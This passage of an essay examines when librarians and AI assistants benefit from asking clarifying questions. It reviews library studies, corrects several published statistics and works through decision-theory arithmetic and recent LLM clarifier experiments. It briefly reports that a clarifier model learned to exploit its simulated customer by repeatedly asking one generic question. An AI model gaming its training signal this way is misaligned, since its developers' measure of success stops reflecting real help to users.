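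Belkin and colleagues used the shape of the map to classify the problem. Forty links need at least ten words, because nine words can form only 36 pairs, and spreading the links over more words makes the map looser. One student's account of a project on the information services of business institutes produced a map of 25 words. Only one map had the minimum of ten, and when the researchers read the description behind it, they agreed that its author had an unusually well-defined problem. They judged that ordinary best-match retrieval would suit only two of the 35 people.

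That figure does not show how many everyday requests to a search engine or an assistant are poorly defined. Nearly all the people the researchers interviewed had come for expert help with a research problem, and the researchers had picked the written requests for their detail. They also called best-match retrieval "intuitively appropriate" for the two, but did not run searches for the other 33 to see whether it would fail.

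The researchers also sent the 27 interviewees their maps. Of the 17 who replied, most said the maps gave a generally adequate picture of what they had known at the time, though a common complaint was that the map linked some ideas too weakly. The researchers admitted that they should have offered a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. The test was also easy to pass, since only unanimous disapproval would have made them fairly sure they should try something else.

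A feasibility study can show that the steps of a design work well enough to justify building it. Here, people were willing to describe a problem when someone asked, and a crude program turned the descriptions into something that most of those who replied accepted. If either step had failed, the researchers would have found out before putting much work into the design. The study could not show that users would get better documents, because the researchers had not yet built the parts that would find documents and discuss them with the user.

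A language model can read the description directly, so the maps are now mainly of historical interest. The opening question is still useful, and so is the minor finding that the eight written requests produced much the same kinds of map as the spoken ones. One of Taylor's librarians had said that having people write down their question "doesn't help one bit", because the writer gets no feedback. Both observations could be right, since a written account can hold as much detail as a spoken one if the writer knows to include it. In a chat, the assistant can also ask for what is missing.

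### A worked example

Suppose the café owner never thought of spreadsheets and typed, "Can you help me sort out the café's finances?" The assistant could offer advertising ideas, a cash-flow forecast, a search for missing takings, a plan to cut staff hours or a costing of the menu. It might ask which she wants, but she doesn't know.

The assistant first asks the café owner about her situation: "What happened that made you ask about this now?" She replies that the café has been fuller than ever since she introduced a new lunch menu in March, but that she has struggled to pay her suppliers for three months running. Advertising is therefore a poor first step, since she has plenty of customers and may be losing money on some of them. A single unexpected bill is also a less likely cause, because the trouble has lasted three months. The timing suggests that the lunch menu is responsible, but isn't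 proof.

The assistant then asks about the gap: "What have you checked so far, and where did you get stuck?" She has compared the till totals with the bank deposits, and they match. The rent and loan payments are the same as last year. She thinks the money must be going on food and wages, but the till report lists only what each dish brought in. Her answer rules out money going missing between the till and the bank, as well as higher rent or loan payments. It also shows that she still needs the cost of each dish.

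Its third question is "What will you do once you know?" She has to send a new menu to the printer on Friday and can change prices or drop dishes, but she has promised her staff their present hours until September. The promise rules out cutting hours, and a full set of accounts would arrive too late. The promise also changes the calculation, because until September she will pay the same wages whatever is on the menu. Any dish that sells for more than its ingredients cost therefore helps to cover those wages. Without the assistant's question, she would probably have counted a share of the wages as part of each dish's cost.

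The vague request is now a definite task. By Thursday, the assistant will use her recipes and supplier invoices to work out how much each lunch dish earns above the cost of its ingredients, per portion and per minute of kitchen time, and suggest which dishes to reprice or drop. It needs the per-minute figure because the kitchen may already be cooking as fast as it can when the café is full.

Her answers have not ruled out waste. The assistant can check for it by multiplying the amount of each ingredient in a portion by the number of portions sold, then comparing the totals with what she bought. If she bought far more than the recipes account for, the kitchen may be throwing food away or serving larger portions than the recipes specify, and new prices won't fix either problem.

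### Users who can't or won't explain

Lin collects several objections from librarians who trained in neutral questioning. Some felt it was prying. Others said it took too long, or worried about uncovering a need too complicated for the library to meet. Supporters replied that an open question lets visitors decide how much to reveal, and that searching for the wrong thing wastes more time than asking a question. They accepted that the library would be unable to meet some needs. An assistant will also encounter needs it cannot meet. The café owner, for example, may need an accountant.

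The reply about privacy holds only if people feel able to decline to answer. On subjects such as AIDS or drug abuse, Lin advises librarians to accept a vague answer without pressing further. Drawing on Dewdney and Michell, Lin also suggests describing what other people want. A librarian might tell someone who wants information on HIV tests that some people want to compare how reliable the tests are, while others want to know when to use each one or where to get it, and then ask which would be most useful. The visitor can choose without disclosing anything personal, but only from the options the librarian lists.

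An assistant should be at least as careful, because its provider may keep a record of the conversation. It can limit its questions to facts that would change the answer. For example, it can ask a user who wants an HIV test how long ago the possible exposure was, because that affects which test will be reliable, but it does not need the other person's name. If the user would rather not say, the assistant can explain how soon after exposure each test becomes reliable, so that the user can choose one without disclosing the date.

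Other users are in a hurry. Dervin's research interviews typically lasted an hour, whereas Ross, Nilsen and Radford put the average reference interview at three to five minutes, and many people will give a chatbot less than that. *LLMREI* (2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about software they want built. It readily accommodated people who said they were short of time or interest, at the risk of missing crucial information. Since the first question may be the only one a user answers, it should usually be about what they are trying to do rather than details of format, which can be asked about later.

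If the user won't answer questions about their situation either, the assistant has to infer the need from the request. Test results may make this look easier than it is, because real users often leave out context that a test supplies. For their test of misconceived requests, Yerukola and colleagues had a language model check whether an expert could reasonably infer the underlying problem from each question, and add a little context if not.

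Some people are willing to explain but have not recognised their own situation. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for advice on being more productive and may not realise that they are burned out. Burnout is hard to put into words, so asking "What's going on?" may only get the reply "I'm not getting enough done". The assistant would do better to ask about things the user can observe, such as when the work began to slip and whether a weekend off helps. If the user has been exhausted for months and rest no longer helps, the assistant has good reason to mention burnout as a possibility before it recommends a new way to organise a to-do list.

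## How often reference interviews find the real need

Asking about someone's situation wastes time if they already asked for what they need. Since the 1940s, librarians have tried to measure how often people first ask for something other than what they need. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because they counted different things in different kinds of library.

### How often the first question misleads

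In April 1941, librarians at 13 American libraries filled in a form for as many questions as they had time to record. The form had one space for what the visitor asked for and another for the exact question. Cole's *Some Characteristics of Reference Work* (1946) used these forms, plus some questions from the St Louis Public Library, to count the people who had not asked for what they wanted. They made up nearly 21% of the people in academic libraries (45 people), nearly 11% in special libraries and about 1% in public libraries (5 out of 467). The students' most common mistake was to ask for material on a large subject when they wanted one aspect of it. One student asked for Bureau of Standards reports but needed a method for analysing part-wool samples, and it was found in *Chemical Abstracts*.

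This method could only catch mistakes that a librarian noticed. A librarian who took a misleading question at face value would have written much the same thing in both spaces. The 1% in public libraries may mean that visitors there asked for simple facts, or that the librarians rarely asked follow-up questions. We can't distinguish these explanations from Cole's figures.

In *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (1977), Halldorsson and Murfin estimated that 20 to 25% of questions in an academic library might not represent what the person needs. They based this on Cole's figure for academic libraries and one from Murfin's master's thesis, an observational study of a university library. In that study, 25% of questions were indirect in some respect, and staff resolved 73% of those.

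Other writers put the figure at about half. *Oranges and peaches* (Dewdney and Michell, 1996) cites earlier studies for this estimate, but it counts questions that require a reference interview, and a question can require one without being misleading. A father who asks for a book about volcanoes for his child may want exactly that, but the librarian still needs to know the child's age. Both estimates could easily be true of the same library.

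On the loosest definition, which counts any question that needs clarifying, almost every question qualifies. Radford and Connaway's team judged that only 24 of 592 library chats needed no clarification. That count depends as much on the team's view of good practice as on the users, and the library scholar Patrick Wilson had already disputed the assumption that every question needs clarifying.

Some first questions are wrong in ways that no librarian could prepare for. Dewdney and Michell retell a story that librarians passed around online, about a desperate undergraduate who demanded a book called "Oranges and Peaches" by "Charles somebody". He then mentioned that his professor had called it the Bible of evolution. He wanted *On the Origin of Species*. Dewdney and Michell drew on several hundred records of interviews that had gone wrong to classify the accidents, but they did not try to count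 how often each kind happens. Such a collection also can't show how often librarians recover, because nobody notices the worst failures, so measuring that requires someone to ask misleading questions on purpose.

### Disguised and mistaken questions at two libraries

Halldorsson and Murfin tested reference staff at two medium-sized university libraries in the American Midwest. At one, professional librarians staffed the reference desk. At the other, staff without library degrees ran an information centre and could call on subject specialists. Seven investigators asked the staff of each library the same 25 pairs of questions, all drawn from Murfin's experience.

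Each time, the investigator looked a little lost, said something like "I'm new here", and then asked a disguised question that named only a broad subject or a type of source. The real need behind "Where are your philosophy books?" was a quotation from Aristotle, and behind "Do you have an index to philosophy?" it was information on how lifestyles relate to architecture. Staff counted as successful if they asked for anything more specific within five minutes, even if they never discovered or met the real need.

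The investigator then asked the same member of staff a question that contained a mistake. Some mistakes were misspellings, such as "Massaponti" for Maupassant. Others were factual, such as asking for the poem "Agnes Eve" by Shelley, when Keats wrote "The Eve of St. Agnes". This time staff succeeded only if they spotted the mistake and found the correct information, or showed the investigator where to find it.

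| Kind of question | What counted as success | Nonprofessionals | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | Asking for more detail | 8 of 11 (73%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Wrong type of source | Asking for more detail | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Misspelling | Correcting the mistake | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Other wrong information | Correcting the mistake | 2 of 13 (15%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

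The published figures cover only 21 of the 25 disguised questions, and the totals for mistaken questions contain an error. With help from colleagues, professionals corrected 15 of 25, which is 60%, not the printed 67%. The 67% may come from a nearby passage about the professionals' three attempts to get help, two of which (67%) succeeded. Nonprofessionals corrected 7 of 25 with help, or 28%, so the gap between the groups is 32 points, not the printed 39. The professionals' successes by type add up to 14, which matches neither their 15 with help nor their 13 without it.

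A larger problem is that each group worked at a single library, so any effect of training is mixed up with differences in workload, policy and what the staff thought their job was. The nonprofessionals seemed to think they were there to teach people to use the library. If an investigator asked for almanacs to literature, the nonprofessionals tended to walk to the catalogue and look under "literature-almanacs", whereas a professional would ask, almost routinely, "What type of thing do you want to look up?" Yet one nonprofessional did as well as any of the professionals. The numbers are also small. If both groups had been equally inclined to ask, a gap as large as the one for wrong sources would appear by chance about one time in seven.

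The study is more informative about which questions are hard, because the order of difficulty was the same in both groups. Professionals nearly always asked something when the form of the request showed that there was more to find out. They did much worse when finding out required a long, awkward conversation. On questions like the one about Shelley, they often showed that they knew something was wrong but stopped after a few perfunctory questions, sometimes when nobody else was waiting. Nobody in either group solved one of these questions without already knowing something about the subject.

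Passing a question on didn't help much either. Nonprofessionals passed on only six of the questions they couldn't answer, and two of those got a correct answer. In one case the nonprofessional repeated the investigator's mistaken information to a specialist, who accepted it without interviewing the investigator again.

### The Maryland surveys

In *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, Dyson (1999) describes a much bigger test of Maryland's public libraries on behalf of the state education department, which organised it. In 1983, testers who did not identify themselves asked the same 40 questions at each of 60 branches, half in person and half by telephone. Librarians answered about 55% of the 2,400 questions correctly. Accuracy was not associated with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff or how busy they were, but it varied with how the librarian communicated.

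Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the results in 1985, and later writers usually quote two sets of figures from them. Librarians negotiated, meaning they worked out with the user what the question was, in 49% of cases. They then answered correctly 62% of the time, while those who didn't negotiate almost never did. Librarians closed with a check such as "Does this answer your question?" in only 12% of cases, and were right 76% of the time when they did and 52% when they didn't.

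These figures can't all describe the same set of questions. The ones for the closing check imply an overall accuracy of

0.12 × 76% + 0.88 × 52% = 55%

which agrees with the survey's main result. If "almost never" means roughly zero, the ones for negotiation imply

0.49 × 62% + 0.51 × 0% = 30%

For this figure to reach 55%, librarians who did not negotiate would need to have been right about 48% of the time, rather than almost never. The advantage of negotiating would then be 14 points instead of about 60.

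Perhaps "almost never" refers to librarians who failed to learn what the user really wanted, whether or not they asked. If the librarians who did learn it were right 62% of the time, they must have handled about 89% of cases for overall accuracy to be 55%. Many of them must then have learned it without negotiating, because the user volunteered it or the request was clear enough. On this reading, the contrast between 62% and "almost never" shows that librarians seldom give the right answer to a question they have misunderstood, as one would expect. It is little evidence of how much asking helps.

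Maryland's results on training are more useful. The department put more than 200 staff from 14 library systems through a three-day workshop and then surveyed the same 60 branches again. Trained librarians answered more than 77% of questions correctly, against 60% for the others. The result is unusual in this field because it follows a deliberate change in what librarians did. Dyson credits the training with the difference but doesn't say the trained staff were chosen at random, so they may have come from libraries that were keener to improve. The workshop also taught a set of model behaviours and had colleagues coach each other afterwards, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 17-point difference came from asking better questions.

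### Visitors with real questions

The Library Visit Study at the University of Western Ontario sent library students to a library of their choice with a question that mattered to them personally. The students were not limited to questions with known answers, as testers in some other studies are. Librarians asked a clarifying question in 51% of visits in the early 1990s and in 48% at the end of the decade.

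In *Voices from the Other Side*, Bidwell (2007) describes a similar study with library students in New Zealand, which counted an interview as having happened if the librarian asked even one question about the need. Catherine Sheldrick Ross, who had worked on the Canadian study, wrote the foreword and was struck by how alike the findings were. She writes that when there was no interview, the librarian might type a few words from the request into the catalogue and silently hand over a list of shelf numbers. One Canadian student who had expected better "felt like dropping out" of library school.

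Ordinary users are much easier to please. For *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995), Jardine surveyed 100 people who had just asked a question at the University at Albany's library, and 99 said they would go back to the same librarian. In an earlier study by Joan Durrance, only 60 to 64% of library students posing as users said so. The Albany librarians knew about the survey and may have tried harder than usual, though their head of department didn't think so.

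Neither figure shows whether the librarians found the real need. Four people in Albany said they had not received a satisfactory answer, yet three of them were still "very satisfied" with the librarian. Someone who gets a good answer to the wrong question will also give a good rating on the form and, unlike these four, may not discover the problem for days.

### What 850 library chats show

Library chat services keep a written record of every conversation, so researchers can study ordinary users without posing as them. Radford and Connaway's team randomly selected 850 transcripts from more than 650,000 sessions held between 2004 and 2006 on a service shared by over a thousand libraries. They excluded 258 that gave no opportunity for clarification, for example because the connection failed. Librarians clarified the question in 74% of the remaining 592. Users offered clarification without being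 asked in 23% of the chats, most often during the search, when some of them could see that the librarian was on the wrong track.

Two-thirds of the librarians' 854 questions were closed. In the chats where librarians asked for clarification, they asked most often about the topic (45% of those chats), then the user's background (31%) and where the user had already looked (20%). The team had no separate category for the user's purpose, which Taylor considered most critical, so the study can't show how often librarians asked about it.

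The team also checked the answers to 134 short factual questions and found that 98 were correct. Librarians had clarified the question before 72 of the correct answers (73%) and had not done so before 21 (21%), while the other five questions needed no clarification. When the team published the results in 2011, they treated these shares of the correct answers as accuracy rates, reporting an increase in accuracy from 21% to 73% when librarians asked clarifying questions.

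To compare accuracy, we need the share of correct answers among the questions librarians clarified and the share among the rest. The article gives enough information to calculate both. Librarians who clarified gave 72 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. There were 36 wrong answers in all, so the other 12 came from librarians who had not clarified.

| What the librarian did | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
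|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the question | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| Did not clarify, leaving out the five correct answers that needed no clarification | 21 | 12 | 64% |
| Did not clarify, including those five | 26 | 12 | 68% |

The advantage shrinks from 52 points to 11, or to 7 if the five are included. The 64% is also slightly unfair to the librarians who didn't clarify, because it assumes that all 12 of their wrong answers were to questions that needed clarifying. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 11-point difference runs from about 7 points worse to 30 points better, so the true effect could be zero.

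The published percentages look so far apart because librarians clarified most of the questions, 96 of 134 (72%). Even if clarifying had made no difference, about 72% of the correct answers would have come after it. Librarians also clarified before two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Even the corrected comparison may mislead, because librarians chose when to clarify. It understates the benefit of clarifying if they did so more often for difficult questions, but overstates it if careful librarians both clarified more and searched better.

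In the team's example of what can go wrong, a user asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving classes". The librarian searched for several minutes and reported that scuba lessons begin somewhere between the ages of 12 and 16. The user, who had meant driving lessons, later got tired of waiting and logged off. The team points out that the librarian could have exposed the typing error immediately by asking whether the user meant scuba diving or skydiving.

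### A null result for open questions

Textbooks especially recommend open questions. In a master's paper, *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual (“Chat”) Reference*, Pellegrino (2004) examined 56 chats from five days at North Carolina State University for evidence that they work. Librarians asked an open question in 11 chats, and 5 of those succeeded (45%). Of the 45 chats without an open question, 31 succeeded (69%). Asking any question at all made no obvious difference either. Of the 34 chats where the librarian asked something, 21 succeeded (62%), compared with 15 of the 22 where the librarian asked nothing (68%).

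Pellegrino could not ask the users whether they had found what they needed. At first she counted a chat as successful if the user said thank you near the end, but users thanked librarians even when the search had plainly failed. She therefore put the doubtful cases into a category called "ambiguous success" and counted no chat as a failure. The sorting depended on her own reading of each transcript.

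Librarians also tended to ask open questions when the request was difficult. One user wanted to know what "latest date needed" meant on an order form, and the librarian explained it without asking anything. Another was writing a paper about the dialect of Long Island and had found very little. The librarian asked where the user had looked, then demonstrated a specialist database. After nearly 50 minutes and two lost connections, the user wrote that "the stress is rising". That topic was already hard to research before the librarian asked an open question, and a simple comparison of success rates does not account for the difference in difficulty between the two chats.

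In some chats the open question revealed what the user really needed, as it should according to the textbooks. One user asked how to search for articles with Ingenta, a document service that people don't generally use for that purpose. The librarian asked, "What articles are you searching for?" and learned that the user wanted one particular article, which a professor had said was available there. Eleven chats are too few to show how often this happens.

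### What carries over to AI assistants

The 20 to 25% figure is a poor guide to how many requests mislead an AI assistant. It comes from people who spoke to a librarian at an academic library, many of them students with assignments. People now ask chatbots simple questions that they would never have taken to a reference desk, which should lower the share. They also ask about medical worries and failing businesses, which may well raise the share. Developers who want to know the rate for an assistant will have to measure it, and should count the requests for which a literal answer would not have helped. Counting every request that an assistant could ask a clarifying question about would give a figure near 100%, which would be of little use.

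Halldorsson and Murfin's ranking of difficulty probably applies only partly to AI assistants. Their staff failed on mistaken questions largely because they lacked subject knowledge, which a language model usually has. It can correct "Agnes Eve" by Shelley and connect a professor's "Bible of evolution" to Darwin without asking. But knowledge of philosophy doesn't reveal that someone who wants a philosophy index is interested in architecture. The café owner's request for a spreadsheet formula is disguised in the same way. It sounds competent, as did the requests for almanacs and indexes, which were the disguised questions that the nonprofessionals most often accepted without probing.

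Developers can also run the experiment missing from all this work, in which an assistant asks a question in a randomly chosen half of similar conversations and answers directly in the other half. Difficult requests would then be about equally common in both halves, which removes the main weakness of the chat studies. Developers would still need a better measure than a thank-you or a rating at the end of the conversation. It would be more useful to ask the café owner some weeks later, when she knows whether she can pay her suppliers.

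Such an experiment would also need to include people whose requests are already fine. Every disguised question in the staged tests hid something, so a librarian who always asked for more detail would have scored 100%. Some people who ask for a literature almanac want exactly that, and for them the extra question is a nuisance, though perhaps a small one. Matthew Marsteller and Danianne Mizzy looked for irritation in 270 library chats and found only five in which a user reacted badly to a clarifying question. But the people in these chats had chosen to talk to a librarian, and probably had more patience for questions than people who expect a chatbot to answer straight away.

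## Deciding whether to ask, guess or take the request as stated

A man who asks a librarian for an almanac of literature may want the almanac itself or a fact he hopes to find in it. The librarian can hand over the book, guess at the fact, or ask. Writers on librarianship have argued for decades about which of these should be the default. Software designers can calculate the answer, at least when they can put rough numbers on the possibilities.

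### The face value rule

Catherine Ross argued in a 2003 article, *The Reference Interview*, that librarians should interview users about almost every request (summarised by Morgenstern, 2009, in *Journal Article Review*). She accepts that some people ask for exactly what they need, but cites an estimate from Dewdney and Michell that about 40% don't. She also thinks an interview saves time, even at a busy desk, because the librarian doesn't go looking for the wrong thing.

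Her position is hard to dismiss because misleading requests often look ordinary. Brown (2008), in *The Reference Interview*, imagines a high school student who asks for the latest issue of *Time*. He may be writing a paper on the Iraq war for a teacher who doesn't accept popular magazines. Or he may have heard about some articles on exercise that actually ran in *Newsweek* three months earlier. In either case, the librarian could quickly give him the issue he asked for, but it wouldn't help him.

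Patrick Wilson had taken the opposite view in 1986, in *The Face Value Rule in Reference Work*. Under his rule, the librarian presumes that "information requested is information wanted" and asks questions only to clarify what the request means. Asking about its purpose is a separate step, for when the librarian has "special reason to suspect ignorance or incompetence about sources". According to Morgenstern, Wilson argued that users may have good reasons to keep their purpose private, and that insisting on hearing it may put them off.

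Respect for the user is the best argument for Wilson's rule. Someone who asks for the law on divorce, or for the side effects of an antidepressant, has probably thought about the matter for much longer than the librarian. Asking what the information is for can provoke the hostile replies that Dewdney and Michell warned about. Most of the people asked also gain nothing from the question. If one request in ten is misleading, nine people have to explain themselves so that the librarian can help the tenth.

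Ross and Wilson would both ask someone who wants "something on Mercury" whether he means the planet or the metal. When a request is clear, Ross would still ask about its purpose, while Wilson would ask only if there were some sign of trouble. Morgenstern sides with Ross because librarians answer only about 55% of questions correctly, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors an interview would have prevented.

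An AI assistant can often avoid the choice by answering first and then inviting the user to say more, as with the café owner's spreadsheet formula. This works when an answer is quick to produce and easy to ignore, but not when the assistant is about to spend an hour of the café owner's time, or several hundred pounds of her money, on one reading of what she said.

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of a question depends on how much better someone can expect to act once they have the answer. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied decision theory to interface design in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. At lower probabilities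 it asked first, and if the probability was too low to justify a question, it did nothing.

Horvitz's equations deal with the choice between acting and waiting. They simplify to a threshold probability, above which the system should act:

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

*B* is what the user gains if the system takes an action they wanted, and *C* is what they lose if it takes one they didn't want. If an unwanted appointment does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is four times as large as the good, the threshold rises to 0.8.

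Horvitz also advised designers to use dialogue to settle important uncertainties, while considering the cost of bothering people needlessly. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, cite this advice and give a formula for the value of the question itself. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

*V*(*q*) = E[ max over *y* of E(*U*(*y*) | *a*) ] − max over *y* of E(*U*(*y*))

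Here *q* is the question, *a* is the user's answer, *y* is any response the assistant could give, and *U*(*y*) is how useful that response would be to the user. E is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks they are. The value of a question is the expected usefulness of the assistant's best response after hearing the answer, minus that of its best response now. This can't be negative, because the assistant is free to ignore the answer. The formula leaves out the drawbacks of asking, so the assistant should ask only if the value outweighs them.

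Suppose the café owner asks which of her dishes earn the most. She could need the figures before wages, or after subtracting a share of the wages from each dish. The assistant puts the probability of the first at 0.7 and of the second at 0.3. The right table is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth 2. If the assistant guesses the likelier reading, it can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If it asks and she is certain to answer correctly, it can expect 10, so the question is worth 2.4. But if she answers correctly only 75% of the time, whichever table she needs, it can expect

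0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0

and the question is worth 0.4. At 70% the question is worth nothing, because her answer is no more reliable than the assistant's guess. If she is right less often than that, the assistant should ignore what she says.

She might well be wrong that often if the assistant asks, "Do you want contribution margin or fully absorbed cost?" She doesn't know either term, so she picks the one that sounds more thorough. Asking more such questions helps less than one might expect. If she answered three, each with a 75% chance of being right and with independent mistakes, the majority would be right 84% of the time. The three together would be worth 1.15, before any deduction for asking them. Her mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because they would all come from the same confusion.

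Users who lack the words for what they want need questions they can answer. The assistant could ask instead, "If you dropped a dish from the menu, would you pay less in wages?" She knows the answer, and the assistant can use it to work out which table would help. If she gets it right 95% of the time, this one question is worth 2.0.

The assistant could also give her both sets of figures in one table. Suppose the unneeded column lowers the value to 9, whichever set she needs. This is still better than guessing, and it makes asking less valuable, since a fully reliable answer would now add only 1 and a 75% reliable answer would add nothing. Horvitz similarly recommended that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week.

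The same arithmetic helps to explain why Ross and Wilson disagree. Suppose a literal answer is worth 10 if the request matches the need and 2 if it doesn't, and asking would reliably show whether it does. If asking subtracts 0.5 for lost time and goodwill, it is worthwhile whenever more than about 6% of requests are misleading. In Cole's figures from the 1940s, 21% of requests in academic libraries were misleading and 1% in public ones, so librarians should have interviewed people only in academic libraries. If people find the question intrusive and it subtracts 2, the threshold rises to 25%, and Wilson's rule of taking requests at face value is better in both kinds of library. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about how often requests mislead and how much people mind being asked.

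The assistant can use the formula only if it can list the possible readings. When the café owner asked for help to "sort out the café's finances", the opening question, "What happened that made you ask about this now?", helped most by suggesting readings the assistant might not have thought of. Pranav M R and colleagues also point out that some questions are useful mainly because the answer makes a later question worth asking. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will undervalue such questions.

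The assistant also has to know what the result is for. In the paper's example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. Asking what wood the table is made of would normally waste the user's time, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, that question could matter more than asking about the food.

### When a wrong guess is expensive

The numbers change if the assistant can do real damage. Suppose an AI agent is about to book a non-refundable flight, and is 70% sure which of two weekends the user means. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one costs 40, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking on a guess now has an expected value of

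0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

so the agent shouldn't book without asking. Horvitz's threshold gives the same result, because 0.7 is below 0.8. A reliable answer is worth 10, about four times as much as in the café example. Even an answer that is right 75% of the time is worth 2.25, provided the agent books only if the answer confirms the likelier weekend and otherwise holds off. When a mistake is this expensive, a doubtful answer can still be useful as a reason to stop.

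Mistakes can also do more harm in long tasks, because later steps build on earlier ones. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers point out that an agent's mistakes can compound from step to step and end in something that nobody can undo.

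Yet one of their main findings was that the agents overwhelmed people with communication. Manus, for example, typically produced a detailed log of its actions. The complaint was not mainly about clarifying questions, and all of the participants were new to such agents. But a user skimming dozens of progress reports could easily miss an important question. An agent should therefore ask about the weekend before it starts comparing flights, since everything else depends on the answer, and use its own judgement on details that the user can easily change.

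### Estimating the value with a language model

Assistants rarely have a list of possible readings of a request with a probability for each. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a language model to measure the uncertainty instead. They trained a small model, the "clarifier", to work alongside an agent that handles customer service requests. After each action the agent takes, such as looking up an order, the clarifier either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

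The clarifier's input is the conversation so far, including the agent's actions and what came back from the shop's systems. In training, the researchers also had a written statement of the customer's true goal, which the clarifier did not see when it chose a question. A second model played the customer and answered. To score the question, the researchers measured how probable the clarifier's model found the text of the true goal, first from the conversation alone and then with the question and answer added:

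score = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before it

They averaged the log probability over the goal's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Before any question, the average was −3.26, which means that a typical token of the goal had a probability of about 3.8%. Asking the customer to confirm that she still wanted the exchange lowered the average slightly and scored −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay revealed the gift card number, which raised the typical probability to about 7.3% and scored 0.65. Asking nothing scores 0, so training teaches the clarifier to stay silent rather than ask a pointless question.

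Training makes the clarifier more likely to ask the kinds of question that scored well, and it learns to say nothing otherwise. Once in use, it can't calculate a question's score, because that would require information about the customer's goal that it doesn't have.

The score measures information, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. In the café example, an answer that is right 70% of the time reduces the assistant's uncertainty by about 0.1 bits, but is useless because it gives the assistant no reason to change its choice of table. The score also treats every token of the goal as equally important. Pranav M R and colleagues weighted each missing detail by importance, but in their tests this ranked the assistants in the same order as equal weights did.

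Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The table shows the averages for the five agents, with an untrained model about five times the size for comparison.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Larger model, untrained | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
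| Small model, trained | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The paper reports that the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points, while adding 0.3 steps. But the paper's results for the five agents average 27.0%, which makes the gain 3.4 points. That average counts the 50 airline tasks as heavily as the 115 shop tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is 2.6 points, or about four more of the 165 tasks per agent. The effect is small, but success rose for all five agents, and the clarifier had trained only on shop tasks, so it probably learned something that carries over to other work.

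Clarifying questions could help only a little, at least for the weakest Qwen model tested. It completed 15.4% of tasks when the simulated customer was vague and 18.0% when the customer explained everything in the first message. With the clarifier, it completed 17.8%, nearly as many as with a perfectly clear request. It still failed at more than four tasks in five, mainly because it had trouble carrying out the work.

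Before training, the small clarifier model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell slightly. During training, the simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal when the clarifier asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", so the clarifier quickly learned to ask little else. The researchers had to train it with a stricter customer, who replied to vague questions with "No, that's all."

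In another case, a traveller wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or the total fare. The clarifier asked which, but the agent had already bought the upgrade, because this system allows questions only after an action. The price turned out to be acceptable, but under the formula a question asked after the decision has no value unless the agent can undo the action.

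The most serious limitation is that this method needs a written goal. The simulated customers know exactly what they want and have only left some of it out, so they can supply a gift card number when asked. Nobody, including the café owner, could have written down her goal in advance, so the method can't yet score the questions that would help her most.

### How much asking users will tolerate

Studies of web search suggest that clarifying questions help only when they are good. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019), Aliannejadi and colleagues found that a single good question could improve the accuracy of the top search result by more than 170%. They chose the question with hindsight, so this is an upper limit. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and colleagues tested questions of varying quality on people. Good questions improved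 search performance and satisfaction, but poor and even middling ones did harm, and users might have been better off without them. This fits the arithmetic above, since a question that people can't usefully answer adds nothing and still takes up their time.

It is less clear how many questions people will put up with. In a study of 1,435 chats with Texas A&M University's libraries, van Duinkerken, Stephens and MacDonald found that 805 users said they were in a hurry. Yet hardly any of the library chat users in Marsteller and Mizzy's study objected to a clarifying question. Perhaps people in a hurry don't mind a question if they can see how it will help, or those who do mind leave instead of objecting.

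A good question can also save time overall. In a preregistered study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people used an assistant over 456 sessions to produce images that matched a reference picture. With the version trained to ask more valuable questions, they got closer matches from fewer questions and spent less time in total. But they had a picture to match, so they could answer almost anything the assistant asked about it. The study therefore gives little evidence of how long people will keep answering questions about a goal they can't describe.

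An assistant can avoid testing the user's patience by making its question optional. It can give the café owner the figures before wages, say that it has assumed her wage bill stays the same, and ask her to correct it if not. If she is in a hurry, she can use the table without replying.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

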